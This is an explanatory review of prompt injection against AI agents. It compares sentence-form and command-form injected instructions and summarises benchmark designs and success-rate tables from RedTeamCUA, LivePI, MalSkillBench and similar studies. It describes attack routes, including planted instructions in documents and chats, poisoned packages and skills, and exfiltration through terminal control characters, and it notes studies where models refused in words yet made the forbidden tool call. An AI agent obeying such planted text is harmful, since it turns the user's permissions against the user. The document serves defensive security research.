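# Language-based and code-based injection against AI agents: why the channel of an injected instruction matters

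## How an agent comes to obey text it was only meant to read

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a command line, in repeated steps. A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions such as opening files, sending messages and running programs, with whatever permissions the user has granted. People use agents to write code, handle email and work through websites. Agents doing this work read a lot of material that their users did not write, and anyone who can add to that material can try to steer them.

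In a prompt injection, an attacker writes text so that the model treats it as an instruction. The agent then does what the attacker wants, using the user's permissions. The text may describe the action in ordinary sentences (a language-based injection) or supply it as code for the agent to run (a code-based injection).

### One step of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle that Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, shares with all other agents. Suppose a user has downloaded a software project and asks the agent to get it running.

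1. The harness places the request in a prompt, along with standing instructions from the developer and a list of the tools the model may call. Software then converts the prompt into tokens, the integers that stand for words and pieces of words.
2. The model produces new tokens. These spell out either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here the model requests the project's installation notes.
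3. The harness opens the file and appends its contents to the prompt.
4. The model runs again on the longer prompt. This time it requests a command for the shell, the program that interprets and runs typed commands, to install a component that the notes list.
5. The harness runs the command. Some harnesses check it against a filter first, or run it in a sandbox that limits what it can reach.
6. The harness appends the command's output to the prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a closing message instead of another tool call.

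The notes enter at step 3 as text for the agent to read. By step 4 they are part of the input from which the model computes its next action, because the agent can follow the notes only if its commands depend on them. The notes also remain in the input for later steps. Bolin points out that each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, and that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls while handling a single request. Until the harness condenses the history to save space, a sentence from the first file can affect any later command.

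Suppose someone has added a paragraph to the notes telling the reader to send the user's saved passwords to an outside address. The harness appends this paragraph along with the rest. If the model responds with a tool call that sends the passwords, that call looks the same as one the user had asked for, because it doesn't record where the instruction came from.

### Direct and indirect injection

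The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts these attacks by who carries them out. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user and types the instructions in, often to get around the developer's restrictions. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who alters something the system will later read, such as a web page or a document, and the user is often the victim.

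Indirect injection goes back to *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could instead leave instructions where an application would retrieve them, and they demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and test applications of their own. An attacker could put the text on a public page, sometimes hidden from human visitors, in code that other programmers import, or in an email. A user might even copy it from the attacker's website and paste it into a chat. That last case is hard to fit into the definitions, because the text arrives in the user's own message although the user did not write it.

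Greshake and colleagues also noticed that an attacker might only need to state a goal, and the model could work out the steps itself. In 2023 this was a qualitative observation about systems with few tools. It matters more for an agent with a command line, which can do most of what a person at the keyboard can do. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses the term "agent hijacking" for indirect injections that lead an agent into unintended, harmful actions.

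### What databases have and language models lack

Programmers met a very similar problem long before language models. Programs use a language called SQL to give commands to databases. Say a shop's website has a box for the customer's surname, and the site's program inserts whatever the customer types into an SQL command that looks up that person's orders. The database receives the command as a single string of characters, and its parser splits the string into commands and values by the rules of SQL's grammar, with no record of which characters came from the programmer and which from the customer. A customer who types SQL instead of a surname can therefore change the command itself, and perhaps read or delete other people's records. This attack is called SQL injection. It is the best-known form of code injection, in which a program passes along input that the programmer meant to be data, and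 an interpreter runs part of it as a command.

Parameterised queries fix the problem. The program first sends the database a command with a gap where the surname belongs, then sends the surname separately as a value to fill the gap. The command's structure is set before the surname arrives, so nothing the customer typed can become a command. MySQL, a widely used database, has offered the technique since 2004, according to CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024). The two US agencies issued that alert because software makers were still leaving the technique out, and attackers had just exploited the omission in a file-transfer product, harming thousands of organisations. The alert also covers the older habit of cleaning suspicious input before use, which stops some attacks but is brittle, and attackers can frequently get past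 it.

NIST describes the weakness in language models as similar to the one behind SQL injection, since in both cases data and instructions share a channel. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against relying on that comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research. David C accepts that the two attacks look alike but objects to the hope that prompt injection can be fixed in the same way, with an equivalent of the parameterised query.

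David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. The developer instructs the model to judge whether a CV meets the requirements, and the CV follows as data. A candidate adds hidden text telling the system to approve the application, and the model may do so. A database can avoid the equivalent mistake because it executes commands but only stores or compares values. A language model processes everything in its prompt the same way, by predicting the next token from all the tokens so far. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to grammar. SQL's grammar lets a parser enforce the boundary between commands and values, but English has no grammatical rule that distinguishes an order from the user from a remark in a document. Developers also train models to follow instructions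 wherever they appear.

Developers label the parts of a prompt. Codex, for example, attaches a role to each item of the initial prompt, and system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank the user's. But the labels reach the model as more tokens in the same sequence, and only training gives them any weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Then they applied the classifier to a conversation in which every word carried the "user" label, including passages written in the style of the model's own private reasoning. The style of those passages overrode their label, and the classifier gave them an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and 2% of being user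 text.

That result came from one conversation and one model, gpt-oss-20b, though Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, they also found that the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. On this account, a planted instruction works when it sounds like the user, regardless of the label around it.

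Some researchers have tried to build the missing boundary into the model. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the first stage of processing, where each token becomes a list of numbers called an embedding. In an ordinary model, a word has the same embedding whether it occurs in an instruction or in a document. ASIDE applies a fixed rotation to the embeddings of data tokens, so the two uses have different embeddings from the start. Averaged across several models, this cut the success rate of indirect injections from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) reports lower attack success on nearly every benchmark tried when models receive their inputs as separate streams. Both projects used fairly small models. Their results suggest that separation inside a model is a matter of degree, unlike the complete separation that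 a parameterised query provides.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that for the usual design this is unavoidable. Part of their proof concerns how well any method could tell, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether that text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

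$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the representations of the two kinds of text lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.9 even the best method misjudges 5% of cases. Only a TV of exactly 1 brings the error to zero.

Instructions and documents share common words, so their raw embeddings certainly overlap. For the deeper layers, where the model has taken context into account, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap without deriving it. The assumption seems reasonable given how often injections succeed, but that part of the conclusion depends on it. The proof also does not establish how often a particular model will fail, and it does not cover systems in which something outside the model decides which tool calls may go ahead.

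Practitioners have mostly reached the same view through experience. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the attack literature, reports broad agreement that prompt injection is in practice "not solvable, only containable". David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises against using one where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

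### Threat models and success rates

Whether an agent is safe against injection depends on the attacker. Security researchers set out their assumptions about the attacker in a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can write to, what the attacker wants and what the attacker cannot touch. In a threat model for the project with the doctored installation notes, the attacker might want the user's passwords and be able to edit files in the project, but be unable to touch the user's messages, the model's parameters or the harness.

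Narisetty and colleagues describe a threat model that they call standard for research on agents. They trust only the developer's instructions and the user's direct input, so web pages, tool results, stored memories and messages from other agents all count as untrusted. The attacker controls at least one untrusted source but not the model's parameters or the software that enforces the rules. The attacker also knows the design of any defence and can revise an attack after it fails. Narisetty and colleagues concede that trusting the user's input can be a mistake, for example when the user pastes in text from an attacker's website.

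The attacker's goal determines which parts of the system matter. For data theft, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of sending information out. An agent that can't send information out could still delete the user's files, so a design that protects adequately against theft may do nothing to prevent sabotage.

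Within a given threat model, researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal. If an attacker tries 200 times to make an agent send out a password file and succeeds 30 times, the rate is 15%. If the agent agrees to send the file but never does, the attempt counts as a failure under this definition.

The attack success rate depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. CAISI tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while attacks that a team developed specifically against that model reached 81%. The model is long out of date, but the gap is a reason to distrust any low rate measured only with a fixed list of old attacks.

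Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be $1 - (1 - p)^k$. With $p$ at 4.7%, that gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower, probably because attacks almost always fail in some test scenarios and succeed quickly in others. Still, a single-attempt test greatly understates the risk from an attacker who can freely try a hundred times.

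An average success rate also doesn't show which tasks succeeded. CAISI measured a mean rate of 57% across five tasks, which ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to downloading and running a malicious script. The script task often succeeded, and it is the one that could give the attacker a foothold for further attacks on the user's computer.

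## What makes an injection language-based or code-based

An attacker who wants an agent to delete a folder can ask for the deletion in a sentence, write out the shell command, or hide the deletion in a program that the agent will install. Researchers have used "code-based" and "code injection" for the last two methods and for several other things, so two results under the same label may concern different attacks.

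### How researchers use the term

In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested computer-use agents, which operate a desktop and a browser. They wrote every attack goal in two versions. For instance, the "language" version tells the agent in a sentence to remove a certain folder, and the "code" version gives the command that removes it. The rest of the attack stays the same. The attacker can type only where a website accepts text, such as a forum comment, a chat message or a shared document, and the text claims that the injected action is necessary for the user's task. The "code" is text in the model's input, and it does nothing unless the agent runs it.

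Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) use "code-based" differently in *LivePI*, a benchmark of attacks on the agent OpenClaw. Their code-based attack, which they call code-carried execution, puts the harmful behaviour in an outside artifact such as a package, script or plugin. The code does harm when the agent runs it, whether or not the model reads it. Their example is a software repository that looks like a developer's toolkit. One of its helper modules contains the attacker's code, which runs as soon as another program imports the module. The attacker only needs the model to use the toolkit, which the user may have asked it to do.

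Work on skills, which are downloadable packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent, has added two more definitions. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) counts malicious code as code injection whether it is in a skill's scripts or in a code block inside the skill's instruction file. This category covers LivePI's definition and part of RedTeamCUA's. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) classifies attacks by what carries them out. In its "instruction-level" attacks, the operating system never executes the attacker's content, and the attack relies on the agent's tendency to follow instructions.

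Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, use "code injection" for one of the attacker's objectives, inserting a backdoor or vulnerability into software. An attacker could pursue that objective entirely in ordinary English. *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* (2025) applies the term to attacks on teams of agents that write programs, and reports that a team with a coder, a reviewer and a tester resists these attacks better than a coder alone or a coder with a tester.

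### Form, surface and interpreter

The channel of an injection is the route by which it takes effect, and it has a form, a surface and an interpreter. The form is whether the attacker wrote the instruction as ordinary sentences or as code. The surface is where the agent meets it, such as a chat message, a document, a rule file or a repository. The interpreter is whatever turns the content into action, which may be the model, the shell or another program.

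Interpreters differ in what they accept. A shell runs a string only if it fits the shell's grammar, whereas a model can act on any text as an instruction. Packaging the text as a skill doesn't change this, because skills define no separation between code and data, as *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out.

Many attacks need two interpreters in turn. In both versions of a RedTeamCUA attack, the model has to accept the text and then the shell has to run a command. With LivePI's toolkit, the model only has to install or import the package, and the Python interpreter then runs the package's code.

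The last interpreter can also be a program that people don't usually think of as part of the agent. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on an assistant running in macOS Terminal. An instruction in a spreadsheet cell led the model to put data from other rows into its reply, inside a sequence of control characters. The model only produced text, but Terminal interpreted the control characters and sent the data out as part of an internet address lookup. The model didn't need to call a tool to leak the data, so a filter on tool calls could have missed it.

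### LivePI's notation

Zhao and colleagues write an attack as a triple:

$$\mathcal{I} = (s, \rho, g_m).$$

Here $s$ is the surface. LivePI's seven surfaces are group chats on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, an email inbox, a local document, links to code repositories, and an online tutorial. The technique, $\rho$, is how the attacker places, phrases or conceals the content. The twelve techniques include a fake trail of approvals, a harmful last item on an ordinary checklist, and code-carried execution. The malicious goal, $g_m$, is what the attacker wants done. The five goals are to email out cryptocurrency wallet files, switch off the firewall and automatic updates, download and run a script, forward a summary of private email, and transfer cryptocurrency.

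LivePI contains 169 of the 420 possible combinations of seven surfaces, twelve techniques and five goals, because most combinations make no sense. The three chat surfaces each use one technique, a direct message to the agent, for all five goals (15 cases). Email, the local document and the tutorial each combine ten text techniques with all five goals (150 cases). Repository links use code-carried execution for four goals (4 cases).

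The notation helps separate the meanings of "code-based", because code can appear in the surface, the technique or the goal. A repository is a surface that contains code, a written-out command or a poisoned module is a technique, and running a downloaded script is a goal. In LivePI, the attacker always asks for that goal through text. RedTeamCUA compares techniques while holding the surface and goal fixed. Maloyan and Namiot use "code injection" to mean a kind of goal.

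However, the notation has no separate place for the interpreter. Eleven of the twelve values of $\rho$ are ways of addressing the model, while the twelfth, code-carried execution, replaces the model with another interpreter. Code-carried execution is also the only technique used on repository links, and it is used nowhere else. Comparing LivePI's repository attacks with its email attacks therefore changes the surface, the form and the interpreter at once.

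An attack succeeds in LivePI when two conditions both hold:

$$\mathrm{Success}_{\mathcal{I}}(\tau) = A_{\mathcal{I}}(\tau) \cdot M_{g_m}(\tau).$$

$\tau$ is the record of the run. $A$ is 1 if the attacker's content affected the run, $M$ is 1 if the run achieved the malicious goal, and each is 0 otherwise. Requiring $A = 1$ keeps unrelated accidents out of the count. This condition suits injected text better than injected code, because an agent that installs a poisoned package may follow the same plan it would have followed with a clean one.

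### Five awkward cases

| Injected content | Form | Surface | What must accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence asking the agent to run a named command | Code if the command is complete, otherwise language | Any text the agent reads | The model, then the shell |
| A command in an installation guide | Code | Document | The model, then the shell |
| An English instruction in a code comment | Language | Source file | The model, then any tool it calls |
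| An instruction in a coding assistant's rule file | Either, often language | Rule file | The model, then any tool it calls |
| A package whose install script does harm | Code | Package or repository | The installer or shell, once the agent starts the installation |

When an injected sentence names a command, a workable test is whether the attacker's own characters reach the shell. The injection is code-based if the agent copies a whole command that the attacker supplied, and language-based with a hint if the attacker only named a program and the model had to compose the command. The distinction is not sharp even within RedTeamCUA, where one of the "language" examples names the program to use and some of its settings.

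A harmful command in an installation guide looks like the text around it, which is also mostly commands. LivePI's online tutorial contains such a command. The user asks the agent to follow the setup steps, so the model has to accept the attacker's step as part of the job. Chang and colleagues use a similar case to argue that nobody can classify an injected instruction without knowing the user's task. A line in a document asking for a report to go to a certain address is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but mere content if the user wanted a summary.

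Guo and colleagues have trouble classifying this kind of case. They illustrate prompt injection with a skill whose list of prerequisites tells the agent to download and run a program. Later they report that 86.3% of the 703 malicious skills they collected from public sources rely on a fake prerequisite, often a variant of the same program, and that prompt injection is nearly absent from the collection. These labels seem inconsistent. The attack needs the model to follow a written instruction and the operating system to run a malicious program, so a classification that allows only "code" or "prompt" could put it in either category.

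A code comment is a note for human readers that has no effect when the program runs. An English instruction in a comment does nothing unless a model reads the file. Etteib and colleagues therefore count instructions in comments as instruction-level attacks, even though the file is a program. Guo and colleagues look for code injection in executable code and for prompt injection in the instruction file, so their definitions seem not to cover this case. A malware scanner that examines what the program does would correctly find nothing wrong with it.

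Rule files tell a coding assistant about a project's conventions. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) gives the first input to the model as

$$I_0 = P_{sys} \oplus P_{sr} \oplus P_{user},$$

where the developer's standing prompt, the skills and rules, and the user's request are simply joined end to end. In the other text-based cases the attacker hopes that the model will take a piece of data for an instruction. A rule file is supposed to contain instructions, and Maloyan and Namiot note that assistants process it as trusted configuration. The surface therefore does much of the attacker's work, whatever the form.

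Skills give the attacker the same advantage. Etteib and colleagues tried to locate injected passages by measuring how much of a small model's attention each passage of a skill drew. On 21 malicious test skills, the injected passage ranked among the top ten 95% of the time but first only 19% of the time, because the legitimate instructions around it also drew the model's attention.

The package with a harmful install script is the clearest example of code-carried execution. The model may inspect the script beforehand and decline to install the package, but the attack doesn't require the model to understand or obey the script. Guo and colleagues found the same malicious code, which gives an attacker remote control of the computer, in both a Python package and a skill, with only the attacker's address changed. The code ran when the package was installed or when an agent used the skill.

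They also define mixed attacks, which need both interpreters. The instruction file gets the agent to prepare an intermediate file, which a script in the skill then uses to complete the attack, and neither part has to look fully malicious on its own.

### The argument that the channel matters

These distinctions would be bookkeeping if a safeguard that stopped one kind of injection could be relied on to stop the rest. There is an argument that it can't:

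1. A safeguard inspects one representation of an attack at one point.
2. Different injections become recognisably harmful in different representations and at different points.
3. Therefore, success against one kind of injection is weak evidence about another.

A representation here is the form in which the attack reaches the safeguard. It could be text entering the model, source code, a command the agent proposes, or a record of what a running program did.

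Most safeguards fit the first premise. A text classifier checks the input before the model reads it, a package scanner checks source code, and a command filter checks commands. Zhao and colleagues built a defence with two layers because they thought checking at either point alone was not enough. They explain that a gate on tool calls acts only after the model has read and reasoned over the attacker's text.

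But their design also shows how the premise could fail. The gate receives the proposed call along with the text layer's findings, the tool's arguments and some of the session's history, so it draws on several representations. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) goes further by applying program analysis to a skill's metadata, written instructions, scripts and reference files together. Such a detector would undermine the premise if it caught language-based, code-based and mixed attacks at similar rates, with tolerable false alarms, when tested on attacks its designers had not seen.

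Giving a detection tool both a skill's instructions and its code is not enough to make it reliable. Guo and colleagues joined each skill's instruction file and scripts into one text and ran existing prompt-injection defences on it. They also tried scanners built for malicious software packages. Among these repurposed tools, those that caught many malicious skills also flagged harmless ones, in the worst case 3,979 out of 4,000. Guo and colleagues conclude that no combination of the tools recovered the relationship between a skill's code and its instructions.

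The attacker who wants a folder deleted illustrates the second premise most clearly. If the attacker writes a sentence describing the folder as a conflict to clear up first, the text may look like ordinary technical advice, and the danger becomes plain when the model writes the deletion command. If the attacker supplies the command, the danger is already visible in the text. If the deletion is inside a package, the text and the agent's installation command can both look routine, and the evidence is in the package's source code or in what the package does to the folder when it runs.

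Guo and colleagues met this difference while building their benchmark. They ran each candidate skill in a sandbox that recorded system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open files, connect to a network or start other programs. Those records were usually enough to confirm attacks that involved code. For prompt injections they had to rely largely on a language model's judgement of what the agent had written. They could verify 94.5% of code injections, 91.9% of mixed attacks and 75.8% of prompt injections. (These are not attack success rates, since a prompt injection that the agent noticed and refused also counted as verified.)

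Part of that gap comes from the attackers' goals rather than the form of the injection. For prompt injections meant to cause the same concrete harms as the code, such as stealing passwords or installing malware, the verified share was 88.2%. It fell to 72.0% for goals like changing the agent's role or biasing its answer. These goals leave less evidence, and the benchmark includes them only as prompt injections. The figures therefore support the premise less strongly than the headline comparison suggests.

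Evidence that different injections look alike at some point would count against the second premise. Injections written as sentences and those written as commands often look alike by the time they reach the shell. Both versions of a RedTeamCUA attack may arrive there as the same command, so for these two forms the premise is plausible for text classifiers but weak for command filters. Evidence that a text classifier caught matched sentences and commands equally often would count against the premise for text classifiers too. Code-carried execution differs because the shell may receive only a request to install something. The channel would hardly matter if every kind of injection had to pass a single check on actions that reliably detected harm.

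*MalSkillBench* again provides the most direct support for this conclusion. The strongest detector designed for skills flagged 98.4% of the malicious skills that used code injection, but it did far worse on prompt injections and on attacks that try to take control of the agent. Testing it on code injection alone would therefore have greatly overstated how well it detects malicious skills.

The mixture of attacks in a test can hide this. A detector that catches 95% of code-based attacks and 30% of language-based ones would score 88.5% on a test set that is 90% code-based and 62.5% on an even mixture. Guo and colleagues found a much larger swing with a real detector, VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus engines. When they scored detectors only on skills collected from public sources, where a single cryptocurrency-theft campaign dominates, VirusTotal's recall rose by 66 percentage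 points, moving it from near the bottom of the ranking to the top.

Studies of refusals support this less directly. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five openly available models the same harmful requests in plain chat and with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary tool setting. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that all six of their models sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden tool call. The effect of safety training on a model's text evidently doesn't carry over fully to its tool calls.

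However, these requests came directly from a user, not from text planted by a third party. Gupta and colleagues also named particular tools in the tool prompts but not in the chat prompts, so the wording changed along with the setting. Their results make the conclusion about injections more believable, but they did not test it.

Chang and colleagues classify injections along nine dimensions, none of which is whether the attacker wrote a sentence or a command. This fits poorly with the emphasis on form, because they included a dimension only if changing it affects which defences apply. Their dimensions include whether the system trusts the source, whether a human reviewer could see and understand the instruction, and whether the instruction takes effect at once or waits for a condition.

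That omission doesn't show that form is irrelevant. Their general position, that a low attack success rate on one benchmark is weak evidence about attacks with other properties, is close to the argument's conclusion. But the omission is a reason to read comparisons carefully, because collections of code-based and language-based attacks will usually also differ in visibility, source and timing, any of which could produce a gap between them. To attribute a gap to form, an experimenter has to write the same goal in both forms and put both versions in the same place.

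## The same attack goal written as a sentence and as a command

RedTeamCUA (Liao and colleagues, Ohio State University, 2025) compares sentence and command versions of 24 attack goals. A 2026 revision adds tests of later models, but the comparison covers only the older ones.

### How the test works

The agents worked on a Linux virtual machine with a browser open on one of three websites. OwnCloud stores and shares documents, RocketChat is a workplace messaging service, and the third site is a copy of the forum Reddit. Liao and colleagues hosted all three themselves, so the attacks could not reach real sites or users.

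In each of the nine user tasks, three per site, the user asks the agent to find technical advice on the site and act on it. The agent might install a Python package that a forum post describes, download a dataset by following a shared document, or ask an IT specialist in a chat how to change the default text editor.

Five of the 24 attack goals steal a file. Another 14 delete, alter or lock files, and the last five disrupt the computer, for example by filling its disk or stopping a service. Pairing every task with every goal gives 216 scenarios. Each scenario has four variants, because the user's instruction can be general or specific and the injection can be a sentence or a command:

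$$9 \times 24 \times 2 \times 2 = 864 \text{ cases}.$$

A specific instruction adds a detail that a knowledgeable user might supply, such as which tool to use.

In one scenario, the user wants the agent to change the text editor on the specialist's advice. The reply in the chat claims that the computer's remote-login service has to stop first. The language version tells the agent to stop the service, while the code version gives the command that stops it. Both then give the genuine command for changing the editor.

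For the main tests, Liao and colleagues started each agent on the page that contained the injection. Otherwise, an agent that got lost on the way there would have looked safe. Each agent had ten steps, and a script then checked the machine to see whether the attacker's goal had been achieved. The researchers ran each case three times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once.

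That rule counts an attack that works occasionally the same as one that works every time. Against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 42.9% of attacks worked at least once, but only 21.6% worked in all three runs. If every run had the same independent chance of success $p$, then $1 - (1-p)^3 = 0.429$ would give a $p$ of about 17%, and only about 0.5% of attacks would work in all three runs. So some attacks worked consistently, while others consistently failed. The comparison between sentences and commands uses only the "at least once" figure, so it could miss a difference in how reliably they work.

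The test covered seven set-ups. Three were general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which controlled the machine by writing short Python programs that moved the mouse and typed. Two were Anthropic's computer-use versions of the same Claude models, which have tools made for controlling a computer. The last two were Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent, with and without the checks that make it pause for the user's approval.

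### Neither form wins throughout

With general instructions, the attack success rates were as follows, in per cent:

| Agent | OwnCloud: code | OwnCloud: language | Reddit: code | Reddit: language | RocketChat: code | RocketChat: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5 | 65.2 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 72.5 | 78.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.9 | 31.9 | 40.3 | 45.8 | 44.9 | 66.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.9 | 33.3 | 41.7 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 63.8 |
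| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 40.9 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 29.2 | 37.7 | 31.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 47.0 | 43.5 | 37.5 | 56.9 | 42.0 | 58.0 |
| Operator without checks | 47.0 | 45.6 | 31.9 | 20.8 | 44.9 | 58.0 |
| Operator | 7.6 | 16.2 | 11.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 8.7 |

A simple way to summarise each row is to average the three sites, giving each the same weight. For the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the code rates of 47.0%, 37.5% and 42.0% average 42.2%, while the language rates average 52.8%. The same calculation gives these means for both kinds of instruction:

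| Agent | General: code | General: language | Specific: code | Specific: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.6 | 70.1 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.1 | 48.1 | 37.8 | 36.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.5 | 45.8 | 36.0 | 33.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 37.8 | 31.0 | 31.1 | 25.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 42.2 | 52.8 | 36.5 | 40.6 |
| Operator without checks | 41.3 | 41.5 | 22.4 | 19.8 |
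| Operator | 8.6 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

With general instructions, language-based injections succeeded more often than code-based ones against six of the seven set-ups, although the difference was negligible for Operator without checks. The exception was the computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where code-based injections had the higher success rate (37.8% versus 31.0%). With specific instructions, code-based injections succeeded more often against five of the seven set-ups.

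The order reverses because specific instructions reduced the success of language injections more than that of code injections. Across the seven set-ups, the mean success rate fell from 43.0% to 32.5% for language and from 39.9% to 33.4% for code. A user who names the tool may give the agent a clearer idea of which steps belong to the task, so that an extra request in a sentence stands out more than an extra command among other commands. Liao and colleagues did not test that explanation, and the differences are small.

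They did test a more cautious setup, in which the user asks the agent only to report the right command without running anything. There, the injections never succeeded against either computer-use version of Claude, but they succeeded in 37% of cases against GPT-4o. All of these injections were written as language, so the test doesn't show whether using a written-out command would have changed the results.

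Chance could account for many of the gaps between the forms. Each percentage in the first table rests on about 70 cases, so a single case moves it by about 1.4 points. If the cases were independent, two forms that worked equally well could easily differ by up to 16 points on one site. Only four of the 42 comparisons between code and language (seven set-ups, three sites and two kinds of instruction) show a larger gap. Language is ahead in all four, and three of them are on RocketChat. A better analysis would pair each sentence with the command for the same goal and count how often one worked and the other failed, but the published table gives only totals.

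In the same experiment, writing the goal as a sentence or as a command also affected the success rate less than the choice of agent or how specific the instructions were. Overall success rates ranged from 7.6% for Operator to 66.2% for GPT-4o. For Operator without checks, the rate fell from 41.4% with general instructions to 21.1% with specific ones.

### Does the form have to suit the site?

Liao and colleagues suggest that an injection works better when its form suits the site. OwnCloud documents often contain snippets of code, so another snippet looks natural there. People mostly write sentences in a chat, which would favour language-based injections on RocketChat. A forum contains both code and sentences, and the two forms of injection did about equally well on the copy of Reddit.

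Across both kinds of instruction, code did better than language on OwnCloud in 11 of 14 comparisons, and language did better on RocketChat in 11 of 14. This fits the hypothesis, but the exceptions are hard to dismiss. With general instructions on OwnCloud, language beat code by 65.2% to 51.5% against GPT-4o and by 16.2% to 7.6% against Operator. On RocketChat, code beat language with both kinds of instruction against the computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The near-tie on Reddit is only an average. Language beat code there by 56.9% to 37.5% against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the largest gaps in the study.

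The pattern could also come from the user tasks, which differ across the three sites. On RocketChat, the user has told the agent to consult a named IT specialist, and the injection arrives as that person's reply. An agent may be more willing to accept an unexplained request from someone its user has chosen to ask, which would make plain-sentence injections more effective there regardless of what people usually write in chats. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could remove the code from the OwnCloud documents, or fill the RocketChat conversation with commands, and see whether the same form of injection still works better.

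### What the two versions have in common

Both versions in RedTeamCUA, including the "code" one, use ordinary sentences to argue that the harmful step is necessary. RedTeamCUA therefore varies how the attacker specifies the action, but not whether the attacker uses language.

Every language version also contains code, because the genuine command for the user's task follows the harmful request. In a published example of file theft, the code version includes a command that displays the file, but the request to send the contents is written as a sentence. This overlap between the forms probably makes the measured gaps smaller than they would be with purer versions of each.

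The two versions still differ in that the code version gives the agent the attacker's harmful command to copy, while the language version leaves the agent to work out the command itself. Deleting a file or stopping a service takes one short command that any of these models could write, so a model that has accepted the attacker's reason has little left to do. The small average difference in results is about what we would expect if persuasion decides most cases.

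A larger difference might appear for goals that take more skill, where a ready-made command would save the agent more work. RedTeamCUA has little evidence on this. Stealing a file takes several steps, and no agent completed a theft on OwnCloud or Reddit in either form, though the agents often tried. GPT-4o, used to judge from the run records whether an agent had attempted the attacker's goal, found that the GPT-4o agent had done so in 73% of theft cases on OwnCloud and 88% on Reddit. So on those two sites, five of the 24 goals add nothing to the comparison of code with language.

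The results also provide little evidence about an injected command with no argument around it, such as one extra line in a long list of installation steps, where the attacker relies on the agent to follow the list without questioning each line. The results provide no evidence about code-carried execution.

### A newer comparison favours code

*Invisible Ink Threats* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) repeated the comparison with seven newer models, using the same kinds of website and a similar way of presenting the injection. Its benchmark, II-Bench, has 444 cases. Many of the attack goals look harmless, such as starring the attacker's software project or installing an irrelevant package, but others involve stealing files or installing software from the attacker.

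In Zhang and colleagues' results, code injections succeeded more often than language injections against every model, with mean success rates of 64.9% and 54.5%. (They report an average advantage of 8.1 points in the text, but the figures in their table average 10.3.) They think agents run a block of code as it stands because it looks like a legitimate step in a tutorial, whereas a request in a sentence makes agents consider its purpose.

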